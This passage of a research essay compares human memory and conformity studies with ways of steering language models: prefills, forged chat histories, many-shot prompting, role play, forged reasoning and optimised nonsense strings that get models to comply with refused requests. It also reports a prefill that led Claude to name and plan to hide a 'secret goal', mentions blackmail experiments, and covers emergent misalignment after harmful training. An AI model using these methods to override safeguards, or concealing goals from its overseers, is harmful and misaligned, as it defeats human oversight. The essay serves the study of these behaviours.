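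Wu also tried simple social pressure on the same comparisons. This time the user described the model's choice correctly, but called the other reply much better and suggested that the model reconsider. Across the thirteen models with usable results, the median rate of giving in was 91.4%. Models that had firmly corrected a false account of their choice abandoned that choice when a user disagreed with it. People can also make false claims to each other about the past, so this lever is not peculiar to models. But the result shows that an exotic method may be much less effective than an ordinary one. Meincke's experiments did not include prefills or forged histories, so they don't show whether exotic or ordinary methods work better on the same requests.

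### Remembering the wrong source

People also confuse their own words and experiences with somebody else's, which psychologists call a source-monitoring error. In 1993, Marcia Johnson and colleagues argued that memories carry no label of their source, so people infer it from qualities such as vividness and detail. Language models have role tags that label the speaker, but they too seem to identify a speaker largely by what the text is like.

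Stille, Norin and Sikström (2017), in *Self-delivered misinformation*, combined this with choice blindness. They showed 54 people a film of a kidnapping, had them fill in a questionnaire about it, and altered three of each person's answers. People accepted 39% of the altered answers as their own. On a later questionnaire, their accounts had shifted towards the altered answer in 68% of these cases, while only 19% of unaltered answers changed. Some participants may have wanted to be consistent with what they had just told the experimenter.

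People can also form false memories of childhood. In *Lasting False Beliefs and Their Behavioral Consequences*, a study of 180 people, researchers falsely suggested to participants that egg salad had made them ill as children. A significant minority came to believe it, although they had denied it at first. *Magic and memory* describes memory conformity, in which one witness's account of an event can become more like another's after they discuss it.

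In all these cases the false information conflicts with something the person already remembers, and the person often rejects it. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* argues that even a weak memory is not enough to make someone accept a forgery. With a model, removing the text removes the conflicting information. Hiding Gemma's earlier answer was enough to make it far more likely to accept bad advice.

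### Crowds and long prompts

Many-shot prompting resembles group pressure. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, participants had to say which of three lines matched a fourth after several actors had given the same wrong answer. The correct answer was obvious, but participants went along with the group about 37% of the time.

Asch also varied the number of actors. One actor had almost no effect, two produced errors 13.6% of the time, and three 31.8%. Larger groups, of up to fifteen, added little. In the many-shot experiments, the probability of a harmful answer was still rising after hundreds of examples, so at first sight models don't level off as people do.

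But the levelling off depends on the task. In 1969 Stanley Milgram and colleagues had groups of people stand on a New York pavement and stare up at a window. One person got 4% of passers-by to stop, and fifteen got 40% to. Bibb Latané later proposed that a group's influence follows a power law:

influence = s × Nᵗ

Here N is the number of people, s reflects things like their status and closeness, and t is less than 1, so each extra person adds less influence than the one before. If t is 0.5, a group has to be four times as large to have twice the influence. Bigelow and colleagues' formula for models discounts later examples in the same way, so the human and model curves may have a similar shape over the range that psychologists can test. Nobody has run a line-judgment experiment with 256 actors giving wrong answers, and a participant facing that many would probably suspect a trick.

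The more important difference is that Asch's participants heard other people's judgements, whereas a many-shot prompt presents the answers as the model's own. The Swedish election survey is a closer counterpart, because the researchers forged an average of 6.8 of each person's own answers. The more lopsided the forged result, the further voting intentions moved, although the correlation was only 0.28. This suggests that forging more answers has more effect on people too. However, the researchers forged more answers for people whose real ones were more one-sided, so the number of forgeries was not the only thing that varied.

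### Playing a part

Role play is the lever with the clearest human counterpart, and it may affect people for longer than it affects models. In a 1954 experiment that Strandberg and colleagues recount, Irving Janis and Bert King asked people to play a role and argue for a prediction, such as how many cinemas would still be open in three years. Those who argued for the prediction aloud moved closer to it than a group who had not, and became more confident.

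Stories can change people's beliefs even when nobody is playing a role. In experiments published in 2000, Melanie Green and Timothy Brock found that readers who were more absorbed in a story, a state they called narrative transportation, held beliefs closer to the story's. Labelling the story as fact or fiction made little difference. For Gemma, by contrast, it made a large difference whether the model was telling a story or answering as itself.

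Professional actors are a closer comparison to a model that has been assigned a character. In a small brain-imaging study from 2019, Steven Brown and colleagues asked trained actors questions that they answered either as themselves or as Romeo or Juliet. Parts of the prefrontal cortex, including areas associated with thinking about oneself, were less active when they answered in character. Any resemblance to a model moving away from its default character along the Assistant Axis may mean very little, because blood flow in the brain and a direction in a network's activity are such different measures.

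An actor can leave her role when the play ends, though what she argued or imagined in it may stay with her. Any effect of a role on a model ends once the text is gone from its context, unless someone copies the text into a new context or trains the model on it.

### Wording, order and layout

People's answers also depend on how a question is worded. In 1941 Donald Rugg compared two versions of a question about speeches against democracy. Among Americans who gave an opinion, 54% of those asked whether the country should forbid such speeches said yes, while 75% of those asked whether it should allow them said no. The two answers mean the same in practice, yet the 21-point gap is larger than most of the gaps between prompt formats in the layout experiments on models.

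People may respond differently to "forbid" and "not allow" because "forbid" sounds harsher, which is a real difference in meaning. That can't explain the results of another experiment Wu describes, in which Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson laid out four identical pairs of stockings and asked people to pick the best. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and they cited differences in the stockings instead.

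Layout matters to people as well. Survey researchers have found that uneven spacing between the options on a scale can shift people's answers. Readers can take the spacing as a clue, because the middle of the page usually marks the middle of the scale. Replacing a dash with a colon gives them less useful information. The effects on people come mostly from words, positions and spacing that carry some meaning or at least catch the eye. Changes in punctuation, spacing and capital letters that a person would read straight past have shifted some models' accuracy by tens of points. Role tags have no human equivalent, because nobody learns who is speaking from a marker in their own thoughts.

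### What people have that models lack

People have evidence about their own actions besides a record of them. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *The right face at the wrong place*, found that people sometimes rejected, with high confidence, the outcome they had wanted if they had reached it through the wrong movement. They were evidently keeping track of what their hands had done as well as what they had got, and the card trick could replace a photograph but not their memory of pointing.

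A model has only the text in its context, where its own earlier words appear in the same form as everyone else's, and it has nowhere private to keep a decision. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), researchers told a model to choose secretly from ten numbered options. When they later asked what it had chosen, its answers were spread across the ten because it had never picked one. When they wrote a secret choice into the model's context, it gave that choice about 99.9% of its answer probability. A person asked to think of a number can remember it privately, and nobody can change it by editing a transcript.

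Whoever controls the string a model reads therefore has a power over it that no psychologist has had over a participant. A developer can rewrite the model's entire past, including its reasoning, and leave it no original to check against. The Swedish researchers needed glue and sleight of hand to alter a few answers on one sheet of paper, and people still corrected 22% of the altered answers they had to explain, often by assuming that they had misread the question.

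A developer can also start again as often as necessary, because a model that receives the same string a second time is in exactly the same state as the first time. Someone can try a thousand forged histories, keep the one that works, and send it to a model that has no record of the other 999. People grow more suspicious with repetition. In the experiment by Grassi and colleagues, each further swap nearly doubled the odds that a participant would speak up.

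## Do the levers act on the character or on the prediction of text?

When a model follows a prefill, the prefill may have changed how the model represents the Assistant, or the model may just be continuing the text in the way it began. Which of these is happening depends partly on what the network contains besides the character. Marks and colleagues, who proposed the persona selection model, leave this open. They ask whether a developer who fully understood the Assistant's personality, beliefs and goals would ever be surprised by what the system did.

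### What might lie behind the Assistant

Marks and colleagues describe several views, which differ mainly in whether the network has goals of its own. They do not state what each view implies for the levers, but some implications are fairly direct.

On the most extreme view, the network is an agent that plays the Assistant for its own reasons. AI researchers often picture it as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster, wearing a friendly mask. Just as an actor playing Hamlet could have the prince argue for higher actors' pay, the agent could change what the Assistant says to serve its own aims. A lever might then change how the Assistant behaves without changing the agent's aims, so the same odd goal should keep appearing whichever character the model plays. In a milder version of this view, the agent is another humanlike character, whose goals would be easier to understand.

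At the other extreme is the view that the network is a neutral simulator, which runs the Assistant much as the laws of physics run a world, and that only the characters have goals. If so, a lever can work only by changing which text is likely, whether through the Assistant's traits or by another route. The strict form of this view also implies that the Assistant's preferences should have no influence when the model writes someone else's words. A looser form allows small additions to the simulator, such as a filter on sexual content.

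Between these extremes, the network might contain a simple mechanism that selects characters. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to make Alice lie, or it could learn to switch to Bob, who doesn't know. In the second case, the system would mislead people although neither character is dishonest. If levers work on a selector like this, a crude cue could change the character abruptly and completely.

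The model might also be the author of a story in which the Assistant appears. In the television series *Breaking Bad*, a decent man gradually becomes a criminal, and a model could give a helpful Assistant a similar arc that the Assistant never planned. A lever would then work by changing the plot or the genre. Kutasov and colleagues explain the blackmail experiments in this way, suggesting that Claude treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story.

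Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect the character to explain most of what a model does, though they do not choose between these views. Post-training may mainly bring out abilities that the base model already has, and reusing a humanlike character is probably easier than learning to pursue goals from scratch. However, networks have learned to pursue goals from scratch in chess and Go, with no characters to draw on. More post-training may give models more opportunity to do the same.

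### Critics of the persona account

The essay *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts the theory for the sake of argument but calls it incomplete, and compares its list of alternatives to free association. Its main argument is that the training data contains no examples of AI systems far more capable than people, so it expects that the Assistant's values would not develop as human values would if developers trained it to that level. A supporting argument, about models that reason before they answer, matters more for the levers. Such a model can reason simply by writing an answer, writing "wait", writing a different answer, and picking the best after a few rounds. This requires machinery that is not part of a character, for avoiding repetition, stopping at the right time and comparing answers.

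A character can still influence which answers come up and which one the model picks. In the essay's example, a baby is between a robot run by Claude and the coffee machine. A friendly Claude would not suggest kicking the baby out of the way, and would reject the idea if it came up. But the essay predicts that large-scale reinforcement learning will strengthen whatever machinery gets results, whether or not it involves a character.

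Some levers might act directly on the prediction of text. Forged reasoning is the obvious candidate, because it supplies a conclusion that the model appears to have reached already. Marks and colleagues say it is unclear whether models treat written reasoning as the Assistant's thoughts or as a calculation that helps produce the Assistant's words.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) challenge one of the theory's main pieces of evidence, the broad misbehaviour that follows training on narrow harmful material, in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They trained models on insecure code or bad advice and tested them on 822 prompts that could have a harmful answer. Before the harmful training, they measured how far each prompt was from the training data in the model's internal activity. The further the prompt, the less malicious the trained model's answer, with an average correlation of −0.73 across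 twelve combinations of model and data. If training had simply swapped one character for another, distance should have mattered much less.

Format mattered too, since the rate of misbehaviour fell by an average of 52.5% when Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, while keeping the content. A defender of the persona account could reply that the format changes what the data implies about its author, because a wrong medical rule looks like a bug in a program but like recklessness in a conversation. But that doesn't explain the effect of distance.

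The same study offers some support for a character-level explanation of role play. Li and colleagues found no relationship between distance and malice when they gave the model a persona through a prompt, without any harmful training. An assigned character apparently affects answers more evenly than harmful training does.

G. and Lindsey question whether a post-trained model is neutral between its characters. They found that Llama was most certain when it read text that it had written as the default Assistant. It was slightly less certain when it wrote and read the text as another character, such as a pirate, and less certain still when it wrote as one character and read as a different one. The pattern was much weaker in the base version. They suggest that post-training moves a model from simulating the Assistant towards "enacting" it, so that it treats the Assistant's words as its own actions.

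### Tests that could separate the explanations

Five tests can help tell character-level and prediction-level explanations apart.

The first is whether the change spreads to unrelated traits. Suppose that the ordinary Assistant gives reckless answers to unrelated questions 1% of the time and a reckless version does so 60% of the time, and that the reckless version starts with a probability of 1%. The overall rate is then

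0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 60% = 1.6%

If a lever raises the probability of the reckless version to 50%, the rate becomes

0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 60% = 30.5%

If the lever affects only the current passage, the rate stays at 1.6%.

Researchers can also reword a lever to test whether its effect depends on its meaning or its exact wording. If the effect disappears even though the new wording implies the same things about the speaker, that is evidence against a character-level explanation. If the effect persists, that is weaker evidence for one, because predicting text also depends on meaning.

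A third test is whether the Assistant's preferences make the lever less effective. If they do, the character must have some influence, although a trained habit can be hard to distinguish from a preference. Researchers can also measure the network's activations along persona directions, such as the Assistant Axis. A lever that changes the character should shift the activations along these directions, and reversing the shift should undo the lever's effect.

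Finally, researchers can try the lever on a base model. If it works equally well there, the traits that developers gave the Assistant cannot be the reason. The lever could still act on a character, because a base model can also infer what sort of person is writing.

### How far examples spread

In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether harmful advice on one subject leads a model to give harmful answers on others. They showed Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless advice about money or extreme sports, then asked it questions on many subjects. They presented the advice either as example answers, with a space for the model to write the next one, or as excerpts from documents. Harmful answers were 30 to 32 percentage points more common after the examples than after the documents, which had almost no effect.

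The gap was about 27 to 30 points on questions unrelated to money, danger, medicine or crime. For example, when asked about feeling isolated after moving abroad, the model that had seen reckless answers recommended cutting off the user's social support. A character-level explanation predicts that recklessness would spread to unrelated topics in this way.

Further experiments made the result harder to interpret. The question-and-answer layout had no effect when labels marked the answers as bad examples or as coming from other people. When Liu and colleagues told Gemini to continue in the style of the documents, the rate of harmful answers rose from 0% to 68%. The same kind of instruction produced no harmful answers when the documents contained safe advice. Liu and colleagues point out that ordinary instruction following could explain this, since a model told to imitate reckless text will be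 reckless whatever it infers about the Assistant.

Liu and colleagues also put the advice into real assistant turns or into the output of a tool. Without an instruction to continue, at most 4.8% of the later answers were harmful in either case. This is a problem for a character-level explanation, because the Assistant's own past answers should be the best evidence of its character.

With the instruction, Gemini became reckless wherever the advice appeared. Grok 4.1 gave harmful answers up to 35.2% of the time after assistant turns, but less than 2% after tool output. Grok responded as if only the Assistant's own conduct mattered, as it would if it were inferring a character, while Gemini seems to have just followed the instruction. Presenting the advice as examples made no difference in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5, so these results do not apply to every current model.

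### The levers compared

The table applies the five tests to each lever. Forged reasoning has its own row because it works differently from changes in layout.

| Lever | Spreads to unrelated traits? | Meaning or surface form? | Do the Assistant's preferences resist? | Do persona directions move? | Does a base model show it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | No direct test, but refusals return at a new turn | A few harmful words outweigh a stated refusal | Often, on matters of taste | No evidence | Yes, in small models |
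| Fabricated turns | In two models, when told to continue | Resistance depends on the position taken, detection on style | Often, on matters of taste | No evidence, but truth directions can flip | No evidence |
| Many examples | In some models | Mostly meaning | Safety training delays the change | Yes | Yes |
| Role play | Yes | Mostly meaning | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Layout and answer labels | No evidence | Surface form | Firm positions mostly hold | No evidence | Layout effects yes, yes/no bias no |
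| Forged reasoning | No evidence | Mostly style | Weakly, in models from 2025 | No evidence, but the role signal moves | No evidence |

The case that a lever acts on the character is strongest for role play. An assigned role changes answers to unrelated questions, moves the model along the Assistant Axis, and draws on characters that the base model already had. But the Assistant does not disappear. In the small Gemma model that Danilov and colleagues studied, a feature that makes the model identify itself as an AI was active in 47% to 98.9% of replies, depending on which of four characters the model was playing.

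Many-shot prompting also seems to act partly on the character, at least in susceptible models. Marks and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues' finding that examples of a trait in a prompt shift the same persona vectors that training shifts. This is better evidence than spread alone, which a model could produce by following an implied instruction.

A prediction-level explanation fits prefills and layout better. A base model has no safety training, yet its output also depends on a prefilled opening, and changes in punctuation carry no information about the Assistant's character. But the Assistant's preferences do affect when a prefill fails. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, all eight models tested were more likely to resist prefilled text that opposed their preferences than text that matched them, with odds 6.5 to 32.4 times as high. The paper cautions that behaviour alone cannot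 show whether a model resists because it has recognised a forgery or because it is reverting to habit.

Forged reasoning fits neither explanation well. The model seems to attribute the forged text to the Assistant, while its representation of the Assistant and the way it continues the Assistant's words may both be unchanged. The evidence that this misattribution causes the model to comply is still weak.

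In the most useful missing experiment, which is probably also one of the simplest, researchers would prefill an answer, let the model finish it, and then ask about something unrelated, both with the answer still in the context and with it removed. If the prefill changed the character, the unrelated answers should change while the prefilled answer is in the context. For now, the best evidence is indirect and comes from the finding that refusals return when software reopens the Assistant's turn.

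### A secret goal of making paperclips

Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants. They wrote the start of its reply themselves, as a line of imitation reasoning in which Claude told itself to be careful not to reveal its secret goal, and stopped just before naming the goal. Claude completed the line with "making paperclips". It then reasoned that it could hide the goal by talking about AI in general, and gave the user an ordinary, helpful answer.

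A machine that turns everything into paperclips is a stock example in discussions of dangerous AI. Marks and colleagues think it extremely unlikely that any part of Claude's training rewarded making paperclips. The unfinished sentence needed a secret goal to complete it, and the network apparently supplied one that an AI in a story might have.

This makes the reply poor evidence of a hidden goal. If someone gave a novelist the opening "The butler's secret was", the ending would reveal more about butlers in novels than about the novelist. The reply also doesn't rule out a hidden goal, because an agent concealing one could name a familiar goal as a decoy. To identify a real one, researchers would need to find the same goal under different openings and in different roles, and show that it affected what the model did.

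The example also doesn't show whether the prefill changed the character. The network may have inferred that the Assistant is scheming, or "paperclips" may just be a likely ending for a sentence about an AI's secret goal. Claude's plan to hide the goal is only slight evidence for the first explanation. It extends the idea beyond one word, but text about a secret often goes on to mention hiding it. A better test would be whether Claude became more secretive about other things.

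### Strings of nonsense

Some attacks use strings of characters that make no sense to people. In 2023, Zou and colleagues had a program adjust such strings until models with openly available weights complied with requests they would normally refuse. It is hard to see what such a string could imply about the Assistant, and Marks and colleagues doubt that the network treats it as evidence that the Assistant will comply.

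They think these strings exploit faults in the simulation. In their analogy, somebody changes how a character in a story behaves by getting the author drunk. The author is still trying to write the character, but does it badly.

The program searches for strings that make the reply begin with a compliant phrase, and this suggests that the attack has two stages. Its chance of success is roughly

P(complies | string) = P(compliant opening | string) × P(continues | opening, string)

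If the string works only by producing a compliant opening, the model should be equally likely to continue from that opening with or without the string. For example, if the string raises the chance of a compliant opening from 0.1% to 60%, and the model continues from such an opening 95% of the time in either case, the attack succeeds 57% of the time. The string's effect on the opening looks like a fault in prediction. After that, the opening acts as an ordinary prefill, except that the model wrote it.

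Researchers could check this by leaving the string in place and starting the reply with a refusal. If compliance fell to the level seen without the string, the reply's opening had caused the increase. If compliance stayed high, the string must also be affecting something after the opening.

The string may also have a meaning within the network that people cannot see. A network represents many concepts in overlapping patterns of activity, and an optimised string might happen to activate the pattern for an eager or obedient character. If so, activity should shift along persona directions before the reply begins. Until someone measures this, calling the string a fault is a reasonable guess, but it doesn't explain how the string works.

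### A coin that favours the Assistant

The coin-flip experiment is the most serious problem for the idea of a neutral simulator. Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly favoured the result that led to its preferred task, even though it was continuing a user's message and not speaking as the Assistant. Its base model treated the coin as roughly fair.

Marks and colleagues give three possible explanations. The network may have acquired the Assistant's preferences, as the masked-agent view holds. It may have learned to write stories in which events go the way the Assistant would like. Or the Assistant's traits may carry over into other speakers' words, which would be compatible with the looser form of the simulator view.

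Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, repeated the experiment on three families of open models. Ten harmless tasks and ten harmful ones made 100 pairs. Each pair appeared in four versions, which varied the order of the tasks and which one went with heads, so a liking for the word "heads" could not affect the average. The measure was

bias = average of [P(harmless result) − P(harmful result)]

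A fair coin has a bias of zero. Qwen 2.5 14B's bias of 0.662 means that it assigned the harmless result a probability of about 83%.

The bias was close to zero in base models of almost every size. In each family of chat models, it generally grew with size, although one small Gemma model had a slight bias in the opposite direction. Llama 3.1 8B gave the harmless result a probability of about 54%, while Gemma 3 27B gave it about 79%.

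Nguyen also traced the bias through the stages of OLMo's training. The bias stayed roughly the same when the model learned to imitate example answers, but rose sharply when developers trained the model on pairs of better and worse chat replies. In a parallel version of OLMo, the pairs compared the quality of reasoning instead, and the bias never appeared. The bias therefore seems to come from training on how the Assistant should behave, although that training covered only the Assistant's words.

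The models' preference for the harmless result probably doesn't come from what post-training taught them about users. Safety training includes many harmful requests for the Assistant to refuse, so a model that learned about users from it should expect more harmful requests. The preference also weakened or reversed in models that other researchers had trained to give bad advice, although the ordinary questions in that training contained no sign that users wanted harmful tasks. In Nguyen's tests, Qwen 2.5 14B's probability for the harmless result fell from 81% to about 55% after training on bad sports or financial advice, and the same two kinds of training reversed Llama 3.1 8B's preference.

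The size of the bias also depended on the Assistant's preferences. Nguyen asked six models, in the usual chat format, which task in each pair they preferred. The harmful tasks that a model disliked most tended to bias its coin most, with a correlation of 0.62 across the six models.

A similar bias is less surprising in the Assistant's own turn. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that models asked to pick an activity at random tended to pick ones they preferred, while presenting the choice as random. Giving them a coin-flipping tool greatly reduced the bias. A character who cheats a little would be enough to explain this result, but that cannot be the whole explanation when the bias appears in the model's predictions of what a user will type.

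The strict form of the neutral-simulator view is therefore wrong for many post-trained models. It is still unclear whether the Assistant's influence has spread to other speakers or the prediction of text has itself acquired preferences. Nguyen says the results fit both, and suggests training models to have several distinct personalities to see whether the coin's bias follows each one. Another useful test would be a coin flip that decides something between two strangers. If the model has learned to write stories that end well, the bias should appear there too.

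### Is a character anything more than a pattern of predictions?

A sceptic could say that the contrast between character and prediction is only a matter of description. A language model produces only probabilities for the next token, so every effect on the character is also an effect on prediction. The formula that sums over possible Assistants does not separate the two by itself, because it can fit any behaviour. We can describe any change in the output as a change of character if we may invent a new character for every context, or as a change in how one character's text continues if we allow only one.

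A pattern in a model's answers should count as a character only if it is stable enough that knowing a few of its traits helps predict answers in untested contexts. A character in this sense can help explain the model's behavior even if it is nothing more than text prediction, just as temperature helps predict whether water will freeze even though it is nothing more than the motion of molecules.

Whether a lever acts on the character or on the prediction of text depends on what happens inside the network. *Where is the Mind?* proposes that persona vectors are "gateway features", single directions that shape behaviour across most or all contexts. The character is a useful part of the explanation if moving one such direction changes a model's honesty, tone and attitude to risk together, but not if each change needs a separate adjustment. Versions of this test have supported the character explanation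 for role play, but nobody seems to have tried them on prefills or punctuation.

The two descriptions also imply different remedies, so they are not equivalent. If the levers act on the character, the remedy is a steadier Assistant, whereas if they act on the prediction of text, it is training on replies that have already gone wrong.

Still, the coin-flip result shows that the line between the character and the prediction of text may not be sharp. If post-training has built the Assistant's preferences into predictions about everyone, there may be no neutral prediction to contrast with the character. The distinction would then be a matter of how much of a lever's effect follows the Assistant's traits.

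### Could any result count against the theory?

The other worry is that the persona selection model can explain any behavior. Humanlike behavior supports the theory, and its defenders can attribute strange behavior to a fault in the simulation. When Claude Haiku 4.5 contradicted its own reasoning about 3 + 5, for example, Marks and colleagues suggested that the network had failed to combine two traits of the Assistant it was simulating, being knowledgeable and tending to answer "no" to such questions.

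The theory's explanations of its successes can look just as flexible. If training on insecure code had left models as friendly as before, a defender could have said that most insecure code comes from careless programmers, who are seldom malicious, so the network had correctly inferred a careless but well-meaning Assistant. The examples in the real experiment look more deliberate than ordinary carelessness, which weakens this explanation. But it would have been more convincing to decide whether the code looked careless or malicious before seeing the result.

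Marks and colleagues say that strange behaviour would count against their theory if it consistently served the same end across many of a language model's characters, none of whom would want it. If a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C, the author may want the character to be wrong or may not know any better, and neither is a problem for the theory. But it would be a problem if the number were part of a coded message to the reader, because the words would then serve a purpose unrelated to the character.

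The claim that something is a fault can also be tested, because a fault that comes from limited ability should become rarer as models improve. Miscounting the letters in a word fits this pattern, but the coin-flip bias tends to grow with model size. The bias towards answering "no" is a doubtful case, because Huang found that newer models were not consistently less biased than older ones.

The strongest defence of the theory is that it can make predictions that might fail. For instance, it implies that characters in training stories should influence the Assistant more the more they resemble it, and *Story Imprinting* found that they do. The effect appeared even in the first turn of a conversation, so the model was not just picking up a pattern from earlier replies. It also appeared in base models given a persona through a few examples, which suggests the tendency exists before post-training.

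These results support the general claim that models learn about characters and apply what they learn to the Assistant. They do not show that the character explains everything a model does, and Marks and colleagues say that current evidence gives little reason to prefer one view of what lies behind the character over another. The theory would be easier to test on the levers if its defenders predicted, before each experiment, which unrelated answers a lever should change and which it should not.
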